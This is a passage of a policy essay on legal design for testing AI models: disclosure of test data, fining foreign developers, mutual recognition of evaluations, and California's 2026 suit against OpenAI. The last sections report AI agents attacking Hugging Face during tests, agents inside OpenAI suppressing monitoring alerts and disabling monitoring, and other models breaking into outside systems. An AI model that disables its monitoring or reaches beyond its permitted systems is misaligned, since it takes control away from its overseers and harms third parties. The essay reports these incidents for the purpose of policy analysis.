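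That argument is much stronger against publication than against confidential testing. In 1984 the Supreme Court considered a law requiring pesticide makers to give the government their safety data. It held that the data could be property, but that a company could not claim compensation if it handed over the data knowing that officials might disclose it. The company might have a claim if the law had promised secrecy. An AI law should therefore state in advance what the evaluator will publish and what it will keep confidential, and let the developer raise objections with a neutral official before any disclosure.

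### Developers based abroad

Britain can make testing a condition of selling a model to British customers, wherever the developer is based. Collecting a fine from an American developer is harder, because American courts generally refuse to enforce other countries' penalties. In October 2025 Ofcom, the British communications regulator, fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring a request for information. 4chan refused to pay and sued Ofcom in the United States. Penalties are easier to enforce against the largest AI developers because they have offices, staff and business customers in Britain.

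Developers can still leave the market, and a large fine can make leaving more attractive. Suppose a developer earns $68 billion a year, 4% of it in Britain, and a quarter of its revenue is profit. Its British revenue is then about $2.7 billion and its British profit $680 million. A fine of 3% of worldwide turnover would equal three years of that profit. A small country may therefore get better results from blocking sales of the untested model, since the developer can end its losses by submitting the model for testing.

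A company that leaves a market over regulation may return. On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority announced an order to stop ChatGPT from processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked users in the country. It restored the service four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and an age check. Apple, by contrast, withdrew its strongest encryption option for stored data from British users in February 2025, after the government had reportedly demanded access to such data. A company is more likely to leave if it thinks compliance would damage its product everywhere, so a testing law should not require developers to weaken a model's security.

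Nobody can recall an open model once it has been released, but a court could at least order a hosting site or cloud company to stop supplying it, and could penalise its developer if the developer has assets in the country.

Countries could make compliance cheaper by recognising each other's tests. Since January 2024 Britain's medicines regulator has been able to rely on approvals by trusted foreign regulators, including the FDA, when making its own decisions. In the simplest cases it aims to decide within 60 days. An AI regulator could similarly accept American test results if it received the full report, the method and the logs, and then run only the missing tests.

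Mutual recognition might have helped in September 2026, when the White House asked developers to keep new models from AISI. Britain could have asked to see the American results while it waited. But mutual recognition works only if each country trusts the other's evaluator, and a developer might send its model to the most lenient evaluator. Recognition should therefore cover test results, while each country decides how much risk to accept.

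### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 without any of these new powers. According to Xinhua's summary of the complaint, about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days that July. In August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve all its material on the attack (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026). *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports Bonta's claim in the suit that OpenAI's poor security made the attack "entirely foreseeable".

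California's Unfair Competition Law sets a maximum penalty of $2,500 for each violation, but courts can count many violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations of that law and a related advertising law. If a judge counted OpenAI's statements in a similar way, the total could be far above the $1 million maximum for one violation of SB 53. Bonta would first have to prove that the statements were likely to deceive the public.

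To win on public nuisance, Bonta must show a substantial and unreasonable interference with rights the community shares. Hugging Face found that the agents accessed five customer datasets but did not affect other customer-facing models or applications. OpenAI can argue that this is too little harm to be a public nuisance. Bonta argues that similar failures could endanger critical infrastructure, so a judge may have to decide how much weight to give a danger that has not yet caused much damage.

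Such cases can take many years. Santa Clara County, California, sued paint companies over lead paint in 2000, several other local governments joined, and the suit ended in a $305 million settlement in 2019. A judge could grant Bonta a temporary order much sooner, and OpenAI might settle, but a final judgment could easily come after the company had replaced the models involved several times.

Bonta is also using OpenAI's own disclosures against it. Boone reports that Bonta cites the company's October statement that agents working inside it had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI presents its published reports as part of its effort to fix such problems. Other developers may decide to publish less. A testing law could reduce that risk by giving some protection to companies that report incidents promptly, as American aviation law does for pilots, while keeping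 full penalties for companies that hide them.

If Bonta wins, a judge could order OpenAI to isolate its tests properly and pay for an outside monitor, and could punish it for contempt if it disobeyed. The order would impose a stronger duty than anything in SB 53, but it would bind only OpenAI, even though Anthropic's models have also broken into outside systems during tests.
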